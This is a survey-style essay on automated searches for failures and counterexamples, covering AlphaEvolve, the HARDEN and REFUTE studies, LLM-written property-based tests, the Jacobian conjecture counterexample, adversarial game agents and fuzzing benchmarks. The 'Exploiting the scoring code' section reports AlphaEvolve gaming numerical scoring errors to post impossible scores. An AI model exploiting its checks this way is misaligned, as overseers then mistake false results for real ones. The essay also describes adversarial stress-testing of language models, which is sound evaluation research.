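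The prompt can matter as much as the computing time, and a search that falls short may need only a hint. On a problem about small sets of points in a finite plane, AlphaEvolve at first found sets much worse than the best known. The researchers then told it what size was possible, but not how to reach it, and it soon found sets of that size.

AlphaEvolve also looked for counterexamples to several open conjectures, including Crouzeix's conjecture about matrices and Sidorenko's about graphs, and found none. Some of these searches could have missed a counterexample because of how they scored candidates. For example, Schmeisser's conjecture is that if all the zeros of a polynomial lie in a disk of radius 1, every weighted average of the zeros is within distance 1 of a critical point. The scoring code tested only averages of two zeros, in the ratios 1:1 and 2:1.

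One failed search was more useful than a success. For polynomials of odd degree whose zeros add up to zero, the researchers thought they knew the smallest number α for which

Σ|critical points|⁴ ≤ α · Σ|zeros|⁴

always holds. For degree 5 they expected 0.6, so there should have been polynomials that violate the inequality for any smaller α. AlphaEvolve found none for α between about 0.543 and 0.6. The researchers then saw their mistake. Their value required real zeros of equal size, and five such numbers cannot add up to zero unless all are zero. The zeros 2, 2, 2, −3 and −3 do add up to zero, and give 114/210, or 0.543. The lower value is still a conjecture, because the search shows only that it found no violation.

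### Exploiting the scoring code

A search can raise its score by exploiting errors in the scoring code. In the first problem Georgiev's team tried, the goal was to find a function with a certain property, and the code estimated the necessary areas numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited errors in these estimates. For example, a numerical method that samples a function at fixed points can miss a narrow spike between two of them, which makes the measured area too small. The team could tell something was wrong because the scores were impossibly high, but in a problem without a proven limit, they might have mistaken a similar score for a discovery.

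They would now allow only step functions with steps of fixed width, whose areas can be computed exactly. In other problems they used a fast, approximate check during the search and a slower one afterwards. The slower check catches false results, but the search may still have spent most of its time on them.

Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, used AlphaEvolve on three problems, with about ten separate experiments of a few hours to two days on each. Several short runs worked better than one long one because Bérczi could close loopholes in the scoring between runs. Bérczi also relabeled each test case at random several times and kept the worst score, so that a program could not exploit arbitrary labels.

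A score with no loopholes can still be too flat to guide the search, as a pass-or-fail score is for the faulty adder. Complete success was rare in one of the three problems, so Bérczi also gave credit for each grid column that a program got right. Without such partial credit, the search tends to stall or exploit the scoring code.

### Attacking heuristics while a model designs them

Researchers more often use FunSearch-style loops to design heuristics than to break them. The loop scores each new heuristic on a fixed sample of inputs, and the one that scores best can do badly on other inputs. *RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) tested bin-packing heuristics that language models had written this way. One method, EoH, had trained on five instances. On 5,000 items from five other distributions, its heuristic wasted an average of 4.8% of the bins, measured against a lower bound on the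 number needed, while plain Best-Fit wasted 1.9%.

Every five generations, RAISE pauses its design loop to search for a distribution of item sizes on which the best current heuristic does badly. The search uses an ordinary evolutionary algorithm rather than a language model. The algorithm adjusts the eighteen numbers that describe each candidate distribution, keeping the candidate within a set distance ε of a training instance. RAISE then adds the hardest distribution it finds to the test set and scores all the heuristics again.

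With the best setting of ε, this reduced the average waste to 1.67%. The other three settings gave 1.93%, 2.02% and 2.86%, so only two of the four beat Best-Fit's 1.95%. The paper's headline factor of 19 compares EoH with RAISE on the distribution where they differed most, and the average factor was about 2.9.

Liu's team also tested the method with parts removed. Over all problem sizes, the waste rose from 1.95% to 3.60% without the search for hard inputs, but only to 2.01% without the distance limit. Skipping the step that moves candidates to the edge of the permitted region raised it to 5.96%, so the role of the limit isn't clear. The inner search uses only eight candidates over four generations, which was enough to improve the heuristics but gives little evidence of how badly the final one could do.

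Karimi and colleagues used a stronger tool, an optimizer that uses a mathematical model of a heuristic to find its worst inputs. They started from a method that Microsoft uses to route network traffic, which sends small demands along the shortest path and routes the rest optimally. This method does badly when a few large demands share bottlenecks with many small ones. Given such inputs and explanations of the failures, the language model wrote heuristics that performed about 28 times better in the worst case than FunSearch's.

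Language models could not write the mathematical models that the optimizer needs, so the researchers generated hard inputs only for the original heuristic and used them to judge all its successors. This weakens the comparison, because a new heuristic may have worst cases of its own that these inputs don't reveal, just as KataGo's repaired networks beat the old adversary but lost to a new one.

### When a language model is the oracle

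In bin packing, an exact solver can measure how bad an answer is. Questions in ordinary language have no such check, so a search for hard ones can easily produce broken ones. *HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing test questions about finance, medical research and contracts. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrites each question to make it harder while keeping the expected answer the same. It edits the text directly instead of writing a generator program.

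For each question, the search runs for four generations of 11 variants, and the victim answers every variant ten times. HARDEN keeps the variants with the lowest accuracy, provided that a language model judges the question realistic and finds that the evidence for the expected answer is still there. Each of these two checks is a majority vote of three calls. The victims were three versions of Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.7%, with drops on 52.4% of the questions. With only one rewrite per question, accuracy fell on about 13%.

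These figures mean little unless the rewritten questions still have the expected answers, and the evidence for that is thin. Kumaran and colleagues showed people 40 rewritten questions, 20 of which the language model had rejected as incorrect. The people accepted 39, including 19 of those 20, so either the model's check is far too strict or the people missed the errors. The team then built and labelled a set of 21 finance questions. The check agreed with 18 of their labels, or 85.7%, but with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 97%.

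Even a fairly accurate check can fail when the search selects from this many variants. Suppose one variant in ten is broken and the check misses one in seven of those. With 44 variants, there is a 47% chance that at least one broken variant gets through. The search is likely to keep it, because the victim will usually fail to give the expected answer when the question no longer supports it.

HARDEN discards any variant that the victim model gets wrong all ten times. This removes some broken questions, but it also removes the clearest failures, and a broken question survives if the model gives the expected answer even once. Specialists could estimate the real drop in accuracy more reliably by checking a random sample of the questions that the search kept.

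## Language models that propose counterexamples directly

A language model can also look for a counterexample by reading code, its documentation, a conjecture or the description of a game, and working out where a claim might fail. It proposes an input, or a property that ought to hold, and ordinary software checks it. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve score many model-written programs and select the best, whereas here a single good proposal can be enough.

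Mutation uses no information about what the victim is meant to do, and with only a pass-or-fail mark it needs about 222,000 tries to break the faulty adder. A language model would probably try 999,999 + 1 early on, because a carry through every column is a standard test of addition. If the model proposes the right input directly, it doesn't need a more detailed score to guide the search. But the model can also get the victim's intended behavior wrong and then report correct behavior as a failure.

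### Breaking wrong solutions

Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, tested whether models can find inputs that make programs known to be wrong fail. Their benchmark, REFUTE, contains 324 incorrect solutions that programmers submitted to contests on Codeforces. The model sees the problem and the wrong solution, and writes a program that prints a test input. A validator checks that the input obeys the limits in the problem statement. The input counts as a counterexample if the wrong solution and the official one give different outputs. The team left out problems with several acceptable answers, because a different output might still be right.

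The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting, found counterexamples for 8.6% of the incorrect solutions when given only the problem and the wrong code. The team roughly estimated from contest ratings that o3-mini could solve 48.7% of the same problems from scratch. Showing it the correct solution raised its success rate only to 9.3%, so not knowing the right answer was apparently a small part of the difficulty.

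Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models rarely used random search, which people often use to break solutions. They prompted the models to write a random input generator and a slow but simple solution as the oracle, then compared the oracle's outputs with those of the solution being tested for up to two minutes. On average, 35% of the searches ended in a false counterexample. In 86% of those cases, the model's simple solution was wrong.

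With the official solution as the oracle, DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 4.0% to 15.1%, the highest in the study. DeepSeek-V3 was far weaker than o3-mini at solving the problems, but with a reliable oracle and two minutes of random testing, it had a higher success rate than o3-mini without them. The team reports no result for o3-mini with the same help, so it might have done better still.

REFUTE's selection rules make these rates hard to apply to ordinary bugs. The team discarded 58 of 403 candidate solutions because a random generator, written without seeing the wrong code, broke them within a minute. It discarded another 21 because their programmers had deliberately inserted an error that occurs only when one unlikely constant appears in the input. Random testing would almost never trigger such an error, but anyone who reads the code can see it. The rates are also for models from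 early 2025, and later models may do much better.

### Properties from the documentation

In ordinary software, nobody has marked the program as wrong, and there may be no correct version to compare it with. The model first has to find a claim to test. In property-based testing, a tester writes a property P that should hold for every valid input x to a program f:

x is valid ⇒ P(x, f(x))

The tester also writes a generator that draws random valid inputs. A Python library such as Hypothesis runs the test and reduces any failing input to a simpler one. Thinking of good properties takes knowledge of the program. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) used an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to think of them.

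The agent reads the code and documentation, proposes properties, writes tests and runs them. When a test fails, the agent follows a checklist to determine whether the failure happens again, whether a real user would supply the input, and whether the code promises the property. It then either corrects the test or writes a bug report.

The agent tested 933 modules from 100 Python packages and wrote 984 reports at a total cost of $5,474. One report concerned a function that splits a dictionary (a table of keys and values) into chunks, from a toolkit for Amazon's cloud services. The agent tested the property that joining the chunks gives back the original dictionary. With five entries and a chunk size of two, the function returned the first two entries three times. The function does not crash, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would have missed the error.

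Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, ran nearly the same agent with the newer Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including the database PostgreSQL, the compilers GCC and Clang, and cronie, which runs scheduled jobs on Unix computers. Most of these programs read text in their own language, so a random string would rarely be a valid input.

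The agent wrote a 92-line model of cronie's manual and compared its predictions with the program's own list of upcoming jobs. The manual says that */2 in the day-of-week field means every second day starting on Sunday, which excludes Monday. But for a period starting on a Sunday, cronie's list included a job at midnight on Monday.

Another, more ingenious test checks whether cronie follows the manual's rules for which lines are settings and which are jobs. Cronie's output does not show how it read a particular line, but the agent knew that cronie accepts at most 1,000 settings, so its test writes 1,000 settings and then the line in question. If cronie reports an error, it read the line as a setting. Mutation could produce the same file by chance, but it provides no way to interpret the error.

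Naziri and colleagues sent 180 bug reports to the programs' maintainers, who confirmed 109, rejected 3 and had not yet answered the other 68. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The rest were wrong results, which a search can detect only if it has some information about the right ones.

In 12 hours on 20 processor cores, the compiler fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes in GCC and Clang, and another, GrayC, found 4. The agent's tests found 4 that neither fuzzer found. The fuzzers also ran more of the compilers' code, partly because the agent's tests covered only 30 features of each compiler. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the methods, with the model supplying properties and a fuzzer supplying inputs. They have not tried this, but it makes sense because the two methods mostly miss different bugs.

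### How many reports are real

The share of reports that are real depends mostly on how much filtering has already taken place.

| What people judged | Model | Real failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failures from running the finished tests for 30 minutes | Opus 5 | 9 of 30 sampled |
| Reports the agent had approved | Opus 4.1 | 28 of 50 sampled |
| Approved reports with the top score in a second review by the model | Opus 4.1 | 18 of 21 |
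| Reports the researchers had read and reproduced | Opus 5 | 109 of the 112 that maintainers answered |

The programs and judges differ between rows, so the table can't show whether Opus 5 was more accurate than Opus 4.1. The low rejection rate in the last row is for the whole process, in which another language model discarded likely false alarms and a person then checked each remaining candidate. The rate also leaves out the 68 unanswered reports.

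Maaz and colleagues estimate that each valid bug cost $9.93, which is the $5.56 cost of a report divided by the 56% of sampled reports that were valid. But they sampled only from the 80% of reports that the model ranked highest. If none of the bottom fifth were valid, the cost would be about $12.40, which is still cheap. Validity was also harder to judge than the estimate suggests. Before discussion, the two researchers who scored the sample had an agreement of only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

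Many false reports came from reasonable assumptions that the program was never meant to satisfy. In one case, the agent assumed that a function for calculating Easter would always return a Sunday, and reported that it returned a Friday for the year 2480. The function can return dates in the older Julian calendar, but the test worked out the day of the week as if the date were Gregorian. The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended but agreed that it was confusing. Orthodox Easter can fall in May, but the agent listed such a date as an error in the same report because it had applied the rule for Western Easter.

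In another case, the agent tested whether LookupDict, a class in the package requests, behaved like a dictionary, because of its name and because it was built on Python's dictionary type. It doesn't, and a maintainer had explained in 2022 that it was never meant to.

Instructions to avoid false reports can also make an agent miss bugs. The agent's prompt includes an instruction to prefer missing some valid inputs over testing invalid ones. While testing a function in the machine learning library PyTorch, the agent found and reported a failure, but its finished test no longer generated the inputs that caused the failure, so the test alone would not have revealed the bug. One of the agent's Clang tests checks functions that round memory addresses. It discards any program that fails to compile, so it cannot detect a compiler that wrongly rejects valid code.

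### Familiar cases and known bugs

Language models learn from tests that people have written, so they may favor the inputs people usually try, such as zero, the empty string and the largest allowed number. Neither testing study measured this. Some of the bugs do involve such inputs. In the database ArangoDB, for example, a text-replacement function returned null instead of an empty string when its input was empty. However, that test drew its strings at random, and Hypothesis simplifies failing inputs, so a simple input in a report doesn't show that the model chose it.

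A model's familiar guesses can miss faults if the developer has thought of the same ones. Suppose the developer of the faulty adder stores correct answers for every sum that includes 999,999. This repairs only 18 of the 4.5 million failing questions, but the adder now gets the model's most natural first guess right. A property-based test reduces this risk because its generator draws inputs that the model never listed. But the model still chooses the generator's limits. For example, one of the agent's PostgreSQL tests used tables of one to nine rows, so it could not find a fault that needs ten.

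The bug may also have been described in the model's training data, in which case finding it is closer to recall than to search. Maaz and colleagues gave their agent internet access, so some of its discoveries could have come from published reports.

Naziri and colleagues were more careful. The agent had no web access, and its copy of the code had no change history. A bug that someone else had already reported counted only if the first public report came after the training data ended for the model that found it. For Opus 5, that was May 2026. If the report was older, the researchers repeated the search with Opus 4.8, whose data ended in January, and excluded the bug if Opus 4.8 didn't find it or if the report also predated that model's cutoff.

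By this rule, 44 of the 109 confirmed bugs were independent rediscoveries, and the other 65 were new. Rediscoveries are good evidence that the agent finds bugs that matter to users, though a model's knowledge may not end sharply at its stated cutoff date. The researchers also chose some features to test from records of bugs that developers had fixed. This may have directed the agent towards faulty parts of the programs, even though it received only each feature's name.

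Sinha and colleagues faced the same problem with REFUTE. Codeforces publishes the full test that broke a solution only in trivial cases, so a model can't simply look up the answer. The team also plans to keep adding recent contests, which would allow comparing models using only problems newer than every model's training data.

### The Jacobian conjecture

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that, with the help of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, he had refuted a conjecture that had been open since 1939. Because the conjecture was still open, copying a published counterexample cannot explain the result.

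A polynomial map turns a list of n complex numbers into another list of n complex numbers using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how it scales small volumes around each point. If the map has a polynomial inverse, this determinant must be the same nonzero number everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture was that, conversely, any polynomial map with a constant, nonzero determinant has a polynomial inverse. A counterexample needs a constant, nonzero determinant and two different points that the map sends to the same output.

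As Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, writes it, Alpöge's map sends (x, y, z) to (f₁, f₂, f₃), where

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

At the point (0, 0, −1/4), every term with a factor of x or y vanishes. This leaves f₁ = z = −1/4, f₂ = 0 and f₃ = 0.

At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), the product xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. Then

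f₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The map sends both points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. It also sends a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), there, because reversing the signs of x and y leaves f₁ unchanged and reverses the signs of f₂ and f₃, which are zero here.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which computer algebra confirms almost at once. Gao shows why, building on an explanation by the mathematician David Speyer. The map is a chain of five simpler steps, and its determinant is the product of theirs.

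| Step | New coordinates | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, s = xy, t = x²z | x³ |
| 2 | x, γ = 2 − 3s − t, u = 1 + s | 1 |
| 3 | x, γ, w = γu | γ |
| 4 | C = γx, P = 4w − 3w² + 2γ, Q = w² − w³ + γw | 2γ² |
| 5 | f₁ = Q/C², f₂ = P/C, f₃ = C | −1/C³ |

The product is −2γ³x³/C³, which equals −2 because C = γx. The divisions in the last step leave no remainder, so f₁ and f₂ are polynomials. The calculation fails where x or γ is zero, but the determinant is a polynomial that equals −2 at all other points, so it must equal −2 there too.

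The fourth step makes the map three-to-one. For a fixed w, the point (P, Q) moves along a straight line as γ changes, and that line is tangent to a certain curve in the plane. Three such tangents pass through a typical point, so a typical output comes from three different inputs. Where two tangents merge, an ordinary map of this kind would have determinant zero. In this map, dividing by powers of C sends the merging inputs to infinity instead.

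#### Finding it and checking it

A polynomial in three variables with degree at most 7 has 120 coefficients, so a map made of three such polynomials has 360. Even if every coefficient had to be 0 or 1, there would be 2³⁶⁰ maps, about 2 × 10¹⁰⁸, and Alpöge's map wouldn't be among them because its coefficients run from −3 to 12. Enumerating the maps was therefore infeasible, but checking the proposed one takes minutes.

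Random sampling would not have helped either. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (Pissolato, 2026) proves that, for any fixed limits on the degrees, almost every polynomial map satisfies the conjecture. This is a weak result because the conjecture only concerns maps with a constant determinant, and almost no map of degree above one has one. Mutation could use the number of unwanted terms in the determinant as its score, but the identity map already has a perfect score and is invertible, so the search would need some way to avoid all the invertible maps.

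It isn't clear how Alpöge and the model found the map, even to Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985. He describes a way to find it by hand in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). He starts from the fact that f₃ factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, none of its components can factor in this way. Any map with a constant determinant and a component that factors this way is therefore a counterexample, and proving this doesn't require finding two points with the same image.

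Van den Essen fixed the third component as x + x²y + x³z, which also factors. He assumed that z appears in the other two only to the first power, so the determinant has no power of z above the second. He then required the z² and z terms to vanish and the rest to be constant, choosing the simplest option whenever several worked. The resulting map has determinant −1/9 and becomes Alpöge's when the coordinates are rescaled.

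The algebra is elementary, but van den Essen already knew the counterexample when he began. He took the idea of a third component that factors from Alpöge's map, and until then he had assumed that such an extension to three variables was too much to hope for. His derivation is good evidence that simple methods could find the counterexample, but weaker evidence that anyone would have chosen the right simple method without seeing the result.

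Adding a fourth coordinate that the map leaves unchanged extends the counterexample to four dimensions, and adding more such coordinates extends it to every higher dimension. On 20 July, the day after Alpöge's announcement, a mathematician named Gallagher published a family of three-dimensional counterexamples. For any whole number from three upwards, the family includes a map for which a typical output comes from that many inputs. The two-dimensional case remains open.

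The determinant and the shared image are certain regardless of how the map was found, but the method's reliability is not, because one success doesn't show how many attempts failed or how much of the work Alpöge did himself.

### Writing rewards for game adversaries

Board games and simulated sports are harder for this approach than polynomial maps, because checking a proposed position takes a strong oracle and a proposed strategy must be turned into legal moves for a whole game. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model less directly, to write the reward that trains an adversary against a fixed victim.

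The ARCS system gives OpenAI's GPT-4o a description of the game and prompts it for four reward functions. An adversary trains briefly with each one. GPT-4o then reads the training statistics, picks the best reward and writes four new ones based on it. Four rounds of this were enough, and the adversary then gets its full training with the winning reward. In the sumo match between simulated humanoids, that reward included points for standing upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent, along with the result of the match.

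The table compares this with the method of Gleave and colleagues, which rewards the adversary based only on whether it wins or loses. The last column shows ARCS with further training that focuses on critical states, where a mistake would hurt the victim most.

| Game | Win-or-loss reward | GPT-4o's reward | With critical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo | 37% | 60% | 65% |
| Blocking a runner | 51% | 80% | 85% |
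| Kicking a ball past a defender | 68% | 87% | 91% |

The improvement in the blocking game may come largely from a weak baseline. Gleave and colleagues' adversarial blocker won 86% of its games with a plain win-or-loss reward, slightly more than the full ARCS system. The victims and training budgets may have differed, so these figures aren't enough to tell which method is stronger.

It is also unclear what kind of failure the new rewards expose. Jiang and colleagues describe them as tailored to each victim's weaknesses, but points for balance and ring control would help a wrestler against almost any opponent, so the adversary may win because it has become good at sumo. Wang and colleagues could rule out that explanation for KataGo because their adversary lost to amateurs. A similar test against ordinary opponents would help here.

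ARCS finds the critical states by training a separate network to choose when to replace the victim's action with a random one. In sumo, the victim lost 65% of its matches without interference, 68% when its actions were replaced at random moments and 88% when they were replaced at the chosen ones. The network therefore identified moments when a mistake is especially damaging. But the mistakes were forced, so this test doesn't show that the victim would make them on its own.

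## Checking and comparing the strength of searches

The design of a search hardly matters once it finds a counterexample, but if it finds nothing, the searcher needs to know whether it would have found a failure had there been one. The most direct test is to run the search on victims with known failures. A tester can plant these failures or use brute force to find every failure the victim already has. Testers can also compare methods on the same cases, provided each method gets the same budget.

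### Planting failures

A planted failure is a fault that a tester puts into the victim to see whether a search finds it. Odena and Goodfellow planted a bad loss formula, which TensorFuzz exposed and random search did not. But one fault gives only one yes-or-no result per run. To find out where a search stops working, the tester needs a series of faults, each rarer than the last.

The faulty adder provides such a series if the tester varies the number of columns that the carry must pass through. Each extra column makes the fault ten times rarer. A test of 100,000 random questions has a 99% chance of exposing a fault that needs a four-column carry, a 36% chance for five columns, and a 4% chance for six columns on a wider adder. This test is therefore reliable down to failure rates of about one in 22,000.

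The planted faults also need to differ in kind. The mutation search that scored the length of the carry chain would find every fault in this series within a few hundred tries, so a tester who planted only long carries would rate it as nearly perfect. But after its first step, the search could never reach a fault that occurs only when the two numbers are identical. It keeps every column that adds up to 9, and two equal digits can't add up to 9 because 9 is odd.

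### LAVA and Magma

Fuzzing researchers ran into this problem with LAVA, which inserts bugs into programs automatically. The LAVA-M test suite contains 2,265 such bugs in four small Unix utilities. *Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) points out that they are all of one type, in which the program accesses memory it shouldn't when a value matches a particular constant.

Seven fuzzers each ran on LAVA-M ten times, for 24 hours per run. On the utility *who*, which has most of the bugs, AFL++ triggered 819 and honggfuzz 750, while each of the other five triggered one. AFL++ and honggfuzz have features for matching constants. Honggfuzz, for example, gets feedback on how much of a comparison has succeeded, which turns a pass-or-fail condition into a gradual one. On the real bugs described below, AFL++ performed about as well as plain AFL on most programs.

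The two fuzzers' huge lead on LAVA-M therefore mostly reflected one feature. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers and found that 26 had used LAVA-M, which they describe as now considered flawed.

Hazimeh and colleagues built the Magma benchmark from real bugs. They undid the fixes for 118 reported bugs in the latest versions of seven open-source programs, including the encryption library OpenSSL and the database SQLite. Next to each bug they added a check that records whether an input reaches it, meaning the faulty code runs, and whether the input triggers it, meaning the conditions for the fault hold.

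A fuzzer can trigger a bug without detecting it. One bug in the Magma benchmark makes the image library libpng return two different values for the same information. The usual oracle relies on crashes, so it misses this bug, and a different search method would not help. Recording separately whether a fuzzer reached, triggered and detected a bug shows whether the search or the oracle needs improving.

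The check itself can help a fuzzer find the bug. If the check were an ordinary "if" statement, satisfying it would run a new branch of code, and a coverage-guided fuzzer would save the input as progress. Hazimeh and colleagues avoided this by writing the check as a calculation that runs the same way every time.

In ten 24-hour runs of each fuzzer on each program, the seven fuzzers together ran the faulty code for 74 of the 118 bugs and triggered 43. No single fuzzer triggered more than 37. Running faulty code can be far easier than triggering the bug. All seven fuzzers reached the same OpenSSL bug within 10 seconds, but took up to 20 hours on average to trigger it.

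The 75 bugs that no fuzzer triggered can't all be counted as misses, because some may be impossible to trigger. Hazimeh and colleagues had a triggering input for only 54 of the 118 bugs, and changes elsewhere in a program may have made some of the others unreachable. They took these inputs from public bug reports where they could and otherwise ran fuzzers to get them. They argue that any bias towards bugs that fuzzers can find isn't a problem, because the benchmark will add new triggering inputs as they appear. That is reasonable for ranking fuzzers but less convincing for estimating what share of all bugs they find, because the bugs that every current fuzzer misses are also the least likely to have a known triggering input.

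Planted bugs also go out of date. Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) report in *The Impact of Magma* that the benchmark had grown to 138 bugs, 57 of which no longer applied because the programs had changed. They repaired most of these and retired 11. In new 24-hour runs, three fuzzers triggered 43 of the remaining 127 bugs.

Realistic faults are harder to plant in a neural network. A tester can wrap the network in a short program that changes its answer on chosen inputs, but the network's activations and probabilities won't reflect the fault, so a search that relies on them will look weaker than it is. Training the network to answer those inputs wrongly does change its internal values, but perhaps more than a natural fault would, which could make the search look stronger than it is. Testing with both kinds of fault gives a better idea of how the search would do on a natural one.

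### Failures that brute force has already found

If the domain is small enough, the tester can run the victim on every input and list all its failures. The tester then runs the search on the same domain with a small budget and counts how many of those failures it finds. Because the failures are the victim's own, the tester doesn't have to guess whether they are realistic. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues did this for text models and found that the optimizers available then missed known failures.

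Some of the exhaustive tests described earlier would make good test cases for search methods. For example, a random search of 10,000 positions has a 3% chance of finding any of the 13 mistakes Leela Chess Zero makes with a king and pawn against a king and queen. An evolutionary search that found one in half of its runs, using the same number of positions, would clearly be better than random search at finding real mistakes by a strong engine.

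Victims with no failures are also useful for checking a search. For example, 106 of Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's 12-bit networks made no errors on the held-back questions. If a search restricted to those questions reports a failure in one of these networks, its oracle is wrong.

Small cases can also show how the number of tries a search needs grows with the size of the problem. The faulty adder can be built at any width, so that it fails when the carry passes through every column. The table gives the average number of tries needed to find the first failure. The mutation search starts from a question whose units digits already produce a carry.

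| Digits | Possible questions | Random search | Mutation scored by chain length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ | 222 | 54 |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 2,222 | 108 |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 22,222 | 180 |
| 6 | 10¹² | 222,222 | 270 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 2.2 billion | 810 |

At a million questions a second, brute force can list every failure for up to five digits in under three hours. Tests on those widths would show random search becoming ten times slower with each extra digit, while mutation search slowed only a little. A searcher could use these results to predict the last row, but couldn't check it. The prediction holds only if the wide adder has the same kind of fault as the narrow ones.

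### The same budget, many times

Random search with the same budget is the natural baseline, because it shows what a cleverer method adds. Much of the current standard for such comparisons comes from *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018), which examined 32 fuzzing papers and found problems with the evaluation in every one. More than half of the papers did not report the number of runs.

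Klees and colleagues spent more than 50,000 CPU hours comparing AFL with a newer variant, AFLFast, mostly in sets of 30 runs. On the program *nm*, one AFL run found about 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800, but the medians over 30 runs were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast.

The ranking also depended on the running time and the starting inputs. When both fuzzers started from three sample files for *nm*, AFLFast led after 6 hours, with a median of 4 crashes to AFL's 0, but AFL led after 24 hours, by 14 to 8. Both differences were statistically significant. When they started from a single valid file, the two fuzzers were nearly tied at 23 and 24.

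To get a baseline close to random search, Klees and colleagues switched off AFL's coverage feedback. On the video program FFmpeg, this version found no crashes when it started from an empty file, while ordinary AFL found a median of 382.5. When they started from a valid video, the version without feedback found 5,000 crashes and ordinary AFL found 102. Whether coverage feedback appeared to help or hurt therefore depended on the starting file.

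Those figures count crashes, and many crashes can come from one bug. AFL treats a crash as unique if the input ran a different set of code branches. Klees and colleagues checked this rule on the program *cxxfilt* by rebuilding it 812 times, once for each later change to its source code, and running all 57,142 inputs whose crashes AFL had counted as unique on every version. They counted inputs that stopped crashing after the same fix as one bug. Nearly all the inputs stopped crashing after one of nine fixes. AFLFast had found significantly more "unique" crashes than AFL, but its lead in actual bugs was small and not quite significant (p = 0.066).

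Later work improved less than one might expect. Schloegel and colleagues found that 63% of the 150 papers they examined, published between 2018 and 2023, used no statistical test, and 55% had fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment. They also tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims. For example, a fuzzer called MemLock found many more "unique" crashes than AFL on three programs, but it found only three bugs, while AFL found four.

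Some papers used a statistical test but had too few runs for it to work. The usual choice, the Mann–Whitney U test, ranks all the runs together and calculates how often chance would separate the two groups at least this well. With three runs per group, there are 20 ways to divide the six ranks, and 2 of them separate the groups completely, so the p-value can never be below 10%, however large the difference. With five runs per group, complete separation gives a p-value of 0.8%.

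"Equal budget" needs a definition too. Schloegel and colleagues found eight papers that divided resources unequally, and in four of them the new method got extra, uncounted time to prepare. A fair count should include that preparation and the effort of tuning the method. The chain-length score for the adder, for example, seems to take almost no effort if the count leaves out the work that led someone to suspect carries.

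Which search looks stronger can depend on whether the budget is measured in queries or in time. In *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which a network reads an image and a program reasons about what it read, for example by working out handwritten arithmetic. They gave every search 256 evaluations per starting input and repeated each comparison with ten random seeds. Random search took 71% as long as their best method but found failures at a fifth of the rate per unit of time, so the guided search did better both per query and per unit of time.

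The best method also had a failure rate 2.7 times that of a search using TensorFuzz's feedback. After the researchers grouped similar failures, the ratio fell to 1.9. The method learned its signal weights in separate calibration runs, which the 256 evaluations do not include. A simpler version with fixed weights needed no calibration and still beat random search on every system and task.

### Separating the language model from the loop

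When a language model works inside an evolutionary loop, either the model or the loop could be responsible for a good result. A tester can measure what the loop adds by comparing its result with the best of the same number of independent samples from the same model, and what the model adds by running the same loop with ordinary mutation instead. Researchers tried both comparisons in 2026, mostly on searches for good designs instead of counterexamples. The loops are very similar, but the results may not carry over exactly to counterexample searches.

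*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared existing code evolution systems with two simple ways of sampling programs from a model, one of them independent random sampling. In each of four domains, including mathematical bounds and machine learning competitions, at least one of the baselines matched or beat the purpose-built system at the same budget. According to *Lineage Is Memory* (2026), an audit of 27 systems that use such loops in recommendation and ranking found that none had run a random search at equal budget.

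The loop helps in some cases. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a test on programs that divide a mobile network's capacity, with ten runs of 64 model proposals each. Sampling the model without feedback gained little after the first few proposals, while the evolutionary versions kept improving. This result may not hold at 64,000 proposals, since *Lineage Is Memory* cites a study in which the ranking of strategies reversed when the budget changed.

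Replacing the language model also gives mixed results. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) describes a search for quantum error-correcting codes. A genetic algorithm that edited the same kind of formula as the language model scored 1,037 with 14,000 evaluations, while the language model's best formulas scored 704 after 213,000. But the score measured only how much information the codes hold, not how many errors they can survive. The language model's search had optimized for both, using an unreliable estimate of the second. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the genetic algorithm raised this score efficiently, but much weaker evidence that it found better codes.

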